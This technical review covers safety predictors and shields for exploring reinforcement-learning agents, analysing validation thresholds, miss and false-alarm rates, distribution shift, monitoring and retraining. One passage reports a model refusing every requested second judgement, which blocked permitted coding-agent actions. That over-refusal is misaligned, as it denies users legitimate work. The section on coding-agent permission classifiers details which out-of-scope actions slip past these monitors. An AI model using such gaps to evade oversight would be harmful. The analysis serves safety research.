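Picking the best of several candidates similarly weakens the validation data as evidence. *PACER* (2026), a study of disassembly robots, has one of the few explicit acceptance rules, though it applies to the robot's policy rather than a predictor. A policy must produce no unsafe predictions on the validation data. The study ranked eight candidates on the same 294 rows of data, and their scores differed by less than 0.003. When the researchers resampled the rows, the winner came first only 64.7% of the time. Zero unsafe predictions on 294 independent rows would give an upper bound of 1% on the rate of unsafe predictions for a single candidate, or 1.7% after allowing for eight.

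### What protects the agent until the predictor passes

A predictor that fails validation is still better than letting the agent explore unprotected. A predictor with 90% recall would fail almost any reasonable test, but it would still stop about 1,080 of the fresh Pong agent's 1,200 early unsafe attempts. The validation threshold should determine when the predictor can replace a stronger safeguard, such as a person, a safe policy or a simulator in which accidents are harmless. If no stronger safeguard exists, the choice is between using a poor predictor and not exploring at all.

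Saunders and colleagues suggest starting the blocker with a very low decision threshold and raising it gradually until the agent can learn the task. This is sensible if someone rechecks recall after each increase. In the experiments by Prakash and colleagues, the human handed over to the blocker after at most 1,000 steps, regardless of how well it scored.

Seurin and colleagues used their classifier from the start, with a decision threshold but no accuracy requirement. This was safe because the environment itself rejected every forbidden action.

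While a person still decides which actions to allow, the predictor can score every proposed action without affecting what happens. Comparing its flags with the person's decisions tests it on the current agent's behaviour, and each new episode supplies more data. This adds almost no work because the person is already labelling those actions.

### Recall and catastrophes in Island Navigation

Prakash and colleagues offer a rare chance to compare a blocker's test scores with what happened when it took over. They trained two kinds of agent to cross an island without entering the water. One was an ordinary policy gradient agent. The other, a hybrid, first learned a model of the environment and used it to plan, and its successful runs then gave a policy gradient agent a head start. Each kind of agent had its own blocker, trained on 1,000 steps that a human had supervised. The false-alarm rates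 below are not in the paper but follow from its other scores:

| | Hybrid agent | Policy gradient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker's accuracy | 89% | 78% |
| Blocker's precision | 81% | 70% |
| Blocker's recall | 100% | 96% |
| Implied false-alarm rate | 21% | 39% |
| Catastrophes without a blocker | 100 | 188 |
| Catastrophes with a blocker | 22 | 157 |

The scores also imply that nearly half of the test actions were unsafe, so the precision figures would probably be much lower in use.

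The hybrid agent's blocker had perfect recall in the test, yet 22 catastrophes followed. Chance could explain this if the test was small. The paper doesn't give the test's size, but with 50 unsafe examples, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of about 6%. At that rate, about 370 attempts at unsafe actions would be enough to produce 22 catastrophes. The agent may also have later reached states unlike those in the test. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that a blocker is hard to train for states the agent has never encountered.

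The other blocker allowed 157 catastrophes, but it may still have missed only 4% of attempts to enter the water. Applying that rate to the unprotected agent's 188 catastrophes predicts about 8, but this may undercount the attempts. An unprotected agent that enters the water can't try again in that episode, while a blocked agent must choose another action and may propose the water several times. At a 4% miss rate, 157 catastrophes would take about 3,900 attempts, or just over three in each of the 1,200 episodes, which is plausible for an agent that never learned the task fully. Without a count of attempts, nobody can tell whether the blocker got worse or the agent kept trying.

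The difference of four percentage points in recall doesn't necessarily explain the gap between 22 and 157 catastrophes, because the agents also differed, and the hybrid had far fewer catastrophes even without a blocker. The paper also doesn't report how many runs the counts come from. The experiment does show that many accidents can happen after a blocker achieves 96% or even 100% recall on held-out data. The false alarms apparently did less harm, because the hybrid agent reached the maximum reward even though its blocker flagged about a fifth of safe actions in the test.

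### A detector with 92% accuracy

In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) got better results with a lower-scoring classifier of unsafe states. Their agent had to pass a moving obstacle without hitting it. It first practised for 4,000 episodes on a ten-by-ten grid, where collisions had no real consequences. The researchers labelled a state unsafe if a collision followed within two steps, and trained a classifier on these labels. On three larger grids, a hand-written safe policy took over whenever the classifier flagged the current state.

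The classifier's accuracy was 0.92. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.83 when the practice data came from Q-learning and 0.77 when they came from SARSA, a similar algorithm that takes its own exploratory moves into account. The table gives the share of training episodes that ended in a collision, averaged over 20 runs:

| | Q-learning, no detector | Q-learning, detector | SARSA, no detector | SARSA, detector |
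|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| Task 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| Task 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

Collisions fell by 63% to 94%, and agents reached the goal more often. In every task, collisions fell more with the detector that had the lower F1 score, probably because the learning algorithms differed. Even so, this result is another reason not to use F1 as the validation threshold.

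F1 also doesn't determine the miss rate. If the scores refer to unsafe states, an accuracy of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.83 are compatible with any miss rate from 0 to 29%, depending on how the errors divide between misses and false alarms. For the SARSA detector, the range is 0 to 37%. A designer who knows only accuracy and F1 therefore can't check whether a predictor meets a minimum recall.

Success was easier in this study because the safe policy could get out of the obstacle's path and had the option of standing still, which the learning agent lacked. Entezami and colleagues chose the best of several classifiers, so its published scores may be slightly too high. They didn't test the safe policy with a better or worse detector, so the results don't show how much the detector's quality mattered.

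The collision rates don't include collisions from the practice phase. Over 2,000 episodes on each of the three grids, the detector prevented about 840 of the Q-learning agent's collisions per run. If more than 21% of the 4,000 practice episodes ended in a collision, practice caused more collisions than the detector later prevented. That seems fairly likely, since the agent moved at random 60% of the time during practice. Practice collisions don't matter in a simulator, but they would if the practice area were a controlled part of the real environment, which the researchers also suggest.

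### Error rates on executed actions

The safety critic that Keswani and colleagues tested is part of a method called FOCAL (feasibility-optimized conditional actor learning). FOCAL stayed within its cost limits on every task, even though the critic had miss rates of 12.5% to 25.7%.

Part of the explanation is that the test covers only executed actions. At each step, FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions, discards those that its safety critic flags, and executes the remaining one with the highest expected reward. If the critic flags all 16, FOCAL executes the one that looks least dangerous. An executed action is therefore flagged only if the critic flagged every candidate. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe steps on which that happened, so it is a poor measure of how often the critic flags a single safe action.

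The miss rate is just as easy to misread. On the task with a 12.5% miss rate, the critic flagged the executed action on the other 87.5% of unsafe steps, but FOCAL executed those actions anyway because it had no unflagged candidate. The test also leaves out unsafe candidates that the critic discarded. To measure how many unsafe actions a predictor stops, a test has to include proposed actions as well as executed ones.

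Another experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of how much the filter contributed. With only one candidate, FOCAL has to execute it regardless of the critic's estimate. The robots still stayed within the cost limit on five simulated tasks, none of them among those with published error rates. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 16 reduced the cost from 40% of the limit to zero on one task and from 50% to 42% on another. On the other three, the cost was zero with both one candidate and 16. The policy was evidently fairly safe without the filter, though the critic had also helped to train it.

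The limits also permit some accidents, since a policy counts as safe if its *average* cost per episode stays below 5 or 10, depending on the task. FOCAL learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded data, and its policy stops changing before the test, so it can't drift towards unsafe actions that the critic misses. An agent that kept learning with the same critic could do considerably worse.

### Pretrained and online safety critics

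*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) compares a critic that is ready before exploration begins with one that learns alongside the agent. The agent drives through a simulated town and chooses between *options*, ready-made routines that each take it to the next junction in one direction. Hand-written rules give the probability that a single step is safe. The critic uses these probabilities to learn how likely a whole option is to end without a violation.

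The agent multiplies its own probability for each option by the critic's safety estimate, then rescales the results to add up to 1, without applying a decision threshold. If it would choose each of four options 25% of the time, and the critic's safety estimate is 1% for one and 100% for the others, the probability of choosing the dangerous option falls to 0.3%. If all four estimates are equal, the agent's probabilities stay the same. One version of the critic starts with an estimate of 50% for every option, so an agent that uses it from the first step initially has no protection.

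The researchers trained each agent for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds. On a map where the car sometimes involuntarily repeats its previous move, the pretrained critic reduced violations by 98% compared with a shield that checks only the next step, and the online critic reduced them by 75%. The agent with the online critic therefore had more than ten times as many violations as the one with the pretrained critic. On a larger map, the pretrained critic brought violations close to zero, while the online critic reduced them by 87% compared with the same agent without a shield. Agents with either critic learned to reach the goal.

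This is good evidence for training a predictor before consulting it, because the agent and the task were the same in both cases. The advantage may be smaller in practice, since the counts seem to leave out violations that occurred while the pretraining data was being collected. Ascari and colleagues also assume that the safety rules are correct and that the sensors make no errors. They judge the critic's accuracy from maps of its estimates and give no miss or false-alarm rates, so the results can't show how accurate a critic must be before an agent uses it.

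### Classifiers that vet coding agents' commands

Predictors of this kind now check millions of commands from AI coding agents. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who must approve every command get tired and stop paying attention, so a classifier takes over some of the decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. A classifier that approved everything would therefore agree with users on 97% of requests. The users' approvals would also be poor test labels, because some come from people who weren't paying attention.

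Published error rates vary widely. According to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, Anthropic's predictor raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real requests in tests. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Because the last figure comes from only 52 examples, the true miss rate for such actions could be as high as 28%.

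Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found far higher miss rates in three products. Their tasks included cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and an action counted as out of scope if it touched anything that the benchmark's answer didn't permit:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
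|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex blocked 7% of out-of-scope actions and 10% of permitted ones, so its flags carried practically no information. The main reason was that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of the agent's tools. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. When the researchers added the rules to the requests, the products blocked 74% to 92% of the same actions and at most 3% of permitted ones. A predictor can fail its test because it lacks information that more training won't provide.

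A stronger model didn't help either. With it, Codex missed 82 of the 84 actions, compared with 77 in a repeat of the original test. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but its false alarms on 224 permitted actions from another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134. The stronger model had refused to answer every time the system asked it for a careful second judgement, and the product treats a refusal as a block. A test that required only a minimum recall would have favoured this version.

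Claude Code's original checker also gave inconsistent results, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three separate evaluations. A predictor that varies this much can pass a test simply because the test is repeated, even without retraining, so an acceptance test should run each example several times.

*Parallax* (2026), which describes another system for vetting agents' actions, reports no false alarms on 50 legitimate actions in its default setting. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The default setting also skips the classifier for the kinds of action it judges badly. With the classifier turned on for every kind of action, the system blocked 18 of the 50. In 14 of these cases, the classifier reported a malicious instruction with complete confidence. It had been trained on examples of malicious text rather than on the actions it had to judge,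 so good scores on such text would not have shown how well it judged actions.

These figures come from deployment, where a coding agent may try another command after a block, but its underlying model normally doesn't learn from the result. It therefore doesn't discover over thousands of episodes which unsafe actions get through, the way the Road Runner agent did during exploration. That would change if a company trained its agent with the classifier in place, and the classifier would then probably miss at least as large a share of unsafe commands as it does in deployment.

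In deployment, stating the rules in the request can also reduce the attempt rate. When Yang and colleagues did this and ran the tasks again, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. This option isn't available during early exploration, because an untrained reinforcement learning agent can't read the rules and has to learn them from blocks, penalties or accidents.

### The missing experiment on validation thresholds

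No published study seems to have compared what happens when predictors take over at different levels of tested performance. Designers therefore set the validation threshold by judgement, and experiments don't yet show whether a predictor should take over at a recall of 95%, 99% or 99.9%.

Prakash and colleagues came close to testing this. They trained and evaluated eight blockers, using 500, 750, 1,000 or 2,000 steps of data from each kind of agent, but let only the 1,000-step blockers guard an agent. They deliberately avoided the best blocker because one with perfect scores would have made the safety gains harder to assess.

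As a first experiment, the researchers could have let all eight blockers take over from the person, which would have taken little extra work. Each blocker would need to oversee both kinds of agent over many runs. The researchers would also need to record every unsafe proposal, including the blocked ones, to separate a change in the miss rate from a change in the attempt rate. To compare validation thresholds fairly, they would have to count the human hours spent before each handover, because a stricter threshold keeps the person in charge for longer.

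## Monitoring the predictor during exploration and retraining it

A held-out test measures a predictor on the actions the agent proposed during data collection. An agent that is still learning soon proposes different actions, so a predictor that has passed the acceptance test still needs monitoring and will probably need retraining eventually.

### Why a passed test expires

As the agent's policy changes, it proposes different actions in familiar states and reaches new states. Researchers call this change in which states and actions occur *distribution shift*. *When to ASK* (2026), a paper on agents that ask a language model for advice, points out that an agent can reach new states even when every episode starts in a familiar one, because each step determines where the next begins.

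Blocking makes the change harder to notice because no one sees what the blocked actions would have done. False alarms can therefore go uncorrected, and the missing outcomes also distort any measurement of the predictor in use.

Suppose 20% of an agent's proposals are unsafe early in training. Later only 1% are, but half of those occur in a part of the environment that the agent has just reached, where the predictor catches only a fifth of them. The false-alarm rate is 2% throughout:

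| | Early | Later, familiar states | Later, new states | Later, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Unsafe proposals | 2,000 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Unsafe proposals flagged | 1,800 | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| False alarms | 160 | 189 | 9 | 198 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Accuracy | 96.4% | 98.0% | 90.2% | 97.6% |

Accuracy rises from 96.4% to 97.6% even though the predictor has not improved and its recall falls from 90% to 55%. Accuracy rises because the agent proposes fewer unsafe actions, and the predictor is wrong less often about safe actions than about unsafe ones.

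Even these figures require true labels for the blocked actions. Someone who sees only the accidents and assumes every flag was correct would calculate a recall of 91% for the early data and 85% for the later data (253 correct flags and 45 misses). This method hides most of the decline because it counts false alarms as correct flags.

### A fall predictor on uneven ground

Ju and colleagues tested their fall predictor for a simulated four-legged robot under this kind of shift. They trained it on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with unusually strong pushes. The comparison predictor is again SafeFall:

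| | Missed falls, flat | Missed falls, uneven | False alarms, flat | False alarms, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their safety critic | 8.0% | 17.6% | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| SafeFall | 16.8% | 24.8% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The critic missed more than twice as many falls on uneven ground as on flat ground, but it raised slightly fewer false alarms. Anyone who tracked only false alarms would have concluded that it worked better on uneven ground. It still missed fewer falls than SafeFall on both surfaces, but an acceptance test on flat ground would have greatly underestimated its miss rate on uneven ground.

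The real problem may be larger than these rates suggest. To compare the two predictors fairly, Ju and colleagues calculated the rates from only the last five steps, which is a tenth of a second. A miss therefore seems to mean that the predictor saw no danger even just before the fall, and more misses would probably appear if the test required a useful amount of warning. When the critic did predict a fall, it did so 30 steps ahead on flat ground and 25 on uneven ground, or 0.6 and 0.5 seconds. SafeFall gave 12 and 17 steps of warning. (The published accuracies don't fit the error rates on uneven ground either, so the exact percentages remain doubtful.)

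The researchers also trained robots with each predictor in the safety layer, which adjusts the robot's actions. The two groups coped about equally well with random noise in their actions. With external pushes, especially on uneven ground, the robots trained with the critic succeeded more often and earned more reward. This comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the safety layer needs scores that change gradually with the action, and SafeFall's scores drop abruptly just before a fall. SafeFall's designers meant it to switch on a backup policy, a use that needs less warning.

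How far ahead the predictor forecasts also affects how well it works under a shift. Ju and colleagues tested horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. The shortest reacted too late under strong disturbances, and the longest often intervened too much on terrain unlike the training ground. A horizon of 25 steps was the best compromise.

### What to monitor

No single signal shows whether the predictor still works, because most of them can change for a good reason or a bad one:

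| Signal | Why it might rise | Why it might fall |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | More unsafe attempts, or more false alarms | The agent has learned to avoid danger, or has found dangers that the predictor misses |
| Accidents and near misses | More misses, or more unsafe attempts | Fewer attempts, or a predictor that blocks nearly everything |
| Disagreement between predictors | Unfamiliar inputs | More training data, or errors that all the predictors share |
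| Share of unfamiliar inputs | The agent has reached new states | The agent has settled into a routine, perhaps because the predictor blocks everything else |

In the example above, the flag rate falls from 19.6% to 2.5%, mostly because the agent attempts far fewer unsafe actions, but partly because of the new blind spot.

Near misses are dangerous actions that the predictor fails to flag but that happen to do no harm, such as driving within a few centimetres of an obstacle. If they are ten times as common as accidents, they will reveal a rising miss rate much sooner. Some dangers have no near misses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* assumes that an agent observes only whether a catastrophe occurred, never how likely it was, but acknowledges that close calls are detectable in some cases.

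Designers measure disagreement by training several predictors from different random starting parameters. Ju and colleagues used five and acted on a pessimistic average, which at their setting corresponds to the average of the lowest two estimates. If the five estimates of the robot's chance of staying up were 90%, 90%, 80%, 50% and 40%, the ordinary average would be 70% and the pessimistic average 45%. In the rollouts they show, peaks in disagreement coincided with sharp drops in predicted safety.

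Their safety layer permits a larger violation of the safety condition when the predictors disagree more. The effect is tiny with the published settings, but for most purposes disagreement is a reason for more caution. Agreement between predictors is also weak evidence that they are accurate, because predictors trained on the same data can all lack the same examples.

The most direct check is for a person to label a random sample of recent actions, including unflagged ones. In the later data above, 45 of the 9,747 unflagged actions are unsafe. Labeling 300 of the unflagged actions at random has a 25% chance of finding none of these. But 40 of the 45 are among the 481 unflagged actions in new states, so labeling 100 of those 481 at random would reveal about eight. It makes sense to label mostly actions in new states, and some from other states in case the system is wrong about which states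 are new.

Only the actual outcome can fully settle whether a flag was a false alarm. Where mistakes are reversible, the system can release a small random share of flagged actions and record what happens. If it releases 100 out of 10,000 flagged actions and 70 are harmless, then about 70% of the flags were false alarms, with a margin of error of around nine percentage points. Each released action represents 100 flagged actions, so it should have a weight of 100 in the estimate. This estimate doesn't cover flagged actions whose consequences would be irreversible. Those have to be assessed with a simulator or by a person.

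### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs needs more information than the current observation. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), what counts as unfamiliar in reinforcement learning depends on how the agent interacts with its environment. For example, a state may look normal while a robot's motors respond abnormally.

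Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten trained policies per task. They introduced faults a third of the way through each run, and found that a common test, which compares late scores with early ones, is misleading because many detectors' scores drift upwards even when nothing has gone wrong. On runs without any fault, eight of the 15 detectors still appeared to detect one. In an earlier benchmark, one detector ranked 90% of pairs correctly when the test compared late scores with early ones, but only 54%, little better than guessing, when it compared the same time step in runs with and without the fault.

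Anyone monitoring an exploring agent should make the same correction by comparing step 300 with step 300 of earlier normal runs, not with step 100 of the current run.

Mittag and colleagues recommend a fairly simple detector that uses a model trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. The detector measures how surprising the actual next state is, compares this with the normal level at that time step, and averages over the last 20 steps. A version that also predicts backwards in time ranked 95.8% of pairs correctly, but it had no clear advantage over the simpler one. Averaging made the scores more reliable but delayed the alarms.

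This detector can miss a shift that is important for exploration. If an agent enters a new room where movement works as usual, every transition is easy to predict, so the detector flags nothing, even though the predictor of unsafe actions may have no examples from that room. Measuring the distance from familiar states and actions addresses this gap. Adding this measure brought no discernible benefit in these tests, but they used fixed policies with injected faults, not agents exploring new areas. For an exploring agent, it seems wise to monitor both prediction error and distance.

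### When to retrain and what to test first

Monitoring is of little use unless its results lead to action, so designers should fix the triggers before exploration starts. These seem reasonable:

1. An accident follows an unflagged action. If accidents are serious, one is enough.
2. Labelled samples suggest that the miss rate is above its limit, either overall or in any group of states that the agent now visits regularly.
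3. Released actions show that the false-alarm rate is above its limit.
4. The agent spends more than a set share of its time in unfamiliar states. This calls for new labels and a new test, and for retraining only if the predictor fails.

Where minor accidents are tolerable, the first trigger should allow for chance variation in the number of accidents. If the tested miss rate and the attempt rate imply an average of two accidents a week, six or more would occur in fewer than 2% of weeks. Six is a sensible trigger, although it would probably cause about one unnecessary investigation in a year of weekly checks.

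Retraining takes time, and the agent shouldn't keep exploring with a predictor that has just failed. Until a new version passes validation, the stronger safeguard that the predictor replaced can take over again, at least in the states where the problem occurred.

The new training set should keep the old unsafe examples, because the agent may approach the same dangers again. Lipton and colleagues keep unsafe steps in a separate buffer and draw half of each training batch from it. Ju and colleagues also use a separate buffer but draw 80% of each batch from it, which raises the predictor's scores even more than balanced batches do. A threshold chosen for one version of the predictor may therefore be wrong for the next, so designers need to set it again after each retraining.

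The new version should then pass on old and new held-out data *separately*. Suppose the old test set contains 300 unsafe actions and the new one contains 60:

| | Old data | New data | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 297 of 300 (99%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 309 of 360 (86%) |
| Retrained version | 240 of 300 (80%) | 57 of 60 (95%) | 297 of 360 (83%) |

The current version has the better combined figures, but it misses most of the new dangers. A test on new data alone would favour the retrained version without showing that it no longer detects a fifth of the old ones. If the minimum recall is 95% on each set, neither version passes. Using both and blocking any action that either flags would be a sensible stopgap if the extra false alarms are acceptable for the task.

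Before the new version replaces the old one, it can also score proposed actions during live operation without affecting which ones are taken. Labelling the cases where the two versions disagree is an efficient way to find what has changed, but it won't reveal errors that both versions make.

### A shield that updates every 1,000 episodes

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested a safeguard that updates during exploration. This safeguard, called a *shield*, restricts which actions the agent can take. It is given the states that can follow each action, but not their probabilities. It estimates these from the agent's experience and uses them to calculate the danger, so it learns a model of the environment instead of training a classifier.

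Each estimate is a range that narrows with more data. The default shield allows an action only if, even with the worst values in these ranges, the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action passes, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

At first the ranges are so wide that nearly every action seems unsafe, and the shield mostly relies on its backup rule. That rule allows every action if all of them look equally dangerous, so the shield may give little protection at this stage. The first update comes after 1,000 episodes and changes the shield more than any later one. The agent's reward dropped after this update in three of the five simulated tasks, then recovered as the agent adapted.

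Updating the predictor can lower reward because the agent learned its behaviour under different restrictions and has to relearn part of it. A drop in reward therefore doesn't show that the new version is worse. Designers should record which version was active at each step and give the agent time to adapt before comparing rewards.

In most of the tasks, agents committed about as many safety violations during training with the adaptive shield as with a shield that used the true probabilities. In one task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at every step. The final policy was unsafe in 40% of episodes without a shield and in none with the default shield. But shields with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer allowed the risky road, and the final policy was again unsafe in 40% of episodes. More data would not have corrected this, because the short lookahead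 caused the failure, not errors in the estimated probabilities.

Brorholt and colleagues also varied the time between updates, with 100 training runs for each setting. The table gives the final policy's reward, followed by its share of unsafe episodes:

| Episodes between updates | Avoiding an aircraft | Passing a predator | Avoiding sinkholes | Navigating near a gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
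| 250 | 14.9 (12.9%) | −10.7 (9.7%) | 78.7 (5.4%) | −2.3 (0%) |
| 500 | 15.0 (10.5%) | −10.5 (11.0%) | 84.8 (4.1%) | 3.0 (1.9%) |
| 1,000 | 14.9 (8.3%) | 5.3 (4.5%) | 57.1 (3.6%) | 8.3 (3.9%) |
| 1,500 | 14.8 (7.8%) | 6.2 (3.7%) | 54.4 (3.6%) | 11.0 (3.5%) |
| 2,000 | 14.7 (7.0%) | 6.1 (4.0%) | 57.9 (3.6%) | 12.9 (8.2%) |

The update interval made no difference in the two-road task. In the first three tasks shown here, updating every 250 episodes led to a less safe policy than updating every 2,000. Near the gravity well, frequent updates led to the safest policy, but it earned almost no reward. Frequent updates may do poorly because an early shield, based on little data, commits the agent to the first route that looks acceptable. The researchers observed something similar in the aircraft task, where a cautious shield kept the agent on an imperfect route because alternatives with less data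 looked more dangerous. Frequent retraining is therefore not a safe default, and it seems better to wait until there is enough new data to change the estimates reliably.

On 5% of steps, their method also has the agent choose at random from all actions, including those the shield forbids. When the researchers limited these random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two tasks it missed better routes. This is good evidence that it is useful to allow forbidden actions some of the time. But the rule doesn't account for how bad the consequences might be, and it leaves about five steps unprotected in a 100-step episode. With a real robot, the random choices should exclude irreversible actions.

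### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

A validation threshold applies to an average over the test data, so a predictor can meet it and still miss every unsafe action of a rare kind. States that the agent hasn't reached yet don't affect the average. Raising the threshold wouldn't help with those states, so the system needs a separate rule for states where the predictor has too little training data to be reliable.

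Frye and Feige (2019) use such a rule in *PARENTING*. When their agent enters unfamiliar surroundings, it pauses and offers a person, the "parent", two possible actions. The parent picks one, accepts either, or rejects both, which forces a new draw. The agent then learns to predict the parent's choices. It asks with probability pᶠ, where f is the number of times it has already asked in the same surroundings. With p at 0.5, the probability is 100% for the first question, 50% after one question and 25% after two. With p at 0.99, it is still 61% after 49 questions.

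They tested this on the island from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, training each agent from scratch 1,000 times until it had learned the best policy. The table gives averages per training run:

| Method | Deaths in training | Questions before acting | Later questions about recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning only from later questions | 47 | 0 | 51 |
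| Asking first, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Asking first, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

Most of the reduction came from learning the parent's preferences, which cut deaths from 2,300 to 47 even when the agent never asked before acting. Asking before acting cut them further, to 0.6. The cautious agent asked 49 questions in total, slightly fewer than the 51 needed by the agent that learned only from recordings.

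The method assumes that the parent recognises the dangers, and in the experiments the parent was a program that never made a mistake. It also assumes that the agent can pause safely, which is true on an island but not on a motorway. The agent judges familiarity by the four neighbouring squares, so its surroundings can look familiar even when something further away makes them dangerous.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) trains a classifier to estimate the probability that an agent can still get back to where it started. The agent may be stuck, for example, because a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. If the estimate falls below 50%, the agent asks for help. A person then resets the environment and labels the states visited since the last reset, and the classifier trains again on all labels, old and new.

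Labelling a run takes little work because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. A person can therefore find the first irreversible state by binary search, which takes about 15 labels for a run of 25,000 steps. In a maze task, about 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states. In two tasks with a robot arm, the agent needed 80 and 124 resets, roughly one per 25,000 steps.

This method does less to handle unfamiliar states than its name suggests, because the agent relies on the classifier's prediction without considering its uncertainty. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent first encounters a type of irreversible state late in training, the classifier may label it reversible, and the agent may then stay stuck for a long time without asking for help. A time limit on each run would reduce this problem. In the maze, the classifier also labeled every region off the route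 to the goal as irreversible, including harmless ones. The researchers see this as an advantage because it keeps the agent on the route, but these false alarms would be a serious problem if the goal moved.

Their theorem shows how demanding a guarantee based on a learned classifier can be. The loss in total reward is at most

2δ(R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards, ε is an extra penalty for irreversible states, and δ is the classifier's largest error in *any* state. With rewards from 0 to 1, a negligible ε, γ at 0.99 and δ at only 1%, the permitted loss is 200, twice the highest possible total. One unfamiliar state that the classifier gets completely wrong raises δ to 1, however good the average is.

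The method also assumes that a person can reset the environment and tell whether a state is reversible, and that the best policy never needs to enter an irreversible state. Its most important assumption is that getting stuck is acceptable, because the agent asks for help only after it is stuck.

The theory of asking for help deals with irreversible harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* first proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, so that advice about one gives no information about the others. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them.

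Guarantees therefore need an assumption about what carries over between situations. The paper assumes *local generalisation*, meaning that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. Copying the mentor's action from a situation at distance d adds at most L × d to the chance of catastrophe, where L is a constant. If L is 0.01 and the nearest example is two units away, the added risk is at most 2 percentage points.

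The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm. Before acting, it finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor recommended the action the algorithm now proposes. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks at random occasionally to learn how the mentor behaves in familiar situations too. A predictor of unsafe actions could use the same distance check, since it may have thousands of examples from a state but none of the proposed action there.

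Under these rules, as runs get longer, the agent's added risk of catastrophe over the whole run and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor both approach zero. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that must also earn reward in an environment with irreversible changes. Both results require that the mentor always answers and that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of learnable policies. The mentor need not be perfect, but the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be just as reckless.

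The upper limit on the number of questions rises quickly with the number of variables that describe a situation. With n variables, the limit over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the limit for a million steps is about 3% of steps if n is 1, and 53% if n is 10. With n at 10, the limit would fall to 3% only after 10³³ steps. A real agent that visits a small part of the possible situations could need far fewer questions.

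The theory also assumes that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is, but real detectors make mistakes. When Mittag and colleagues set their detector to catch 95% of abnormal steps, it also flagged 13% of normal ones. At that setting, a person would have to answer a question about every eight steps even if nothing was wrong, and 5% of abnormal steps would still pass without a question. In Ebtekar and Cohen's method, the mentor also takes over at random times for a set number of steps. Because these handovers don't depend on the agent's judgement, they can occur even where the agent is confident and wrong.
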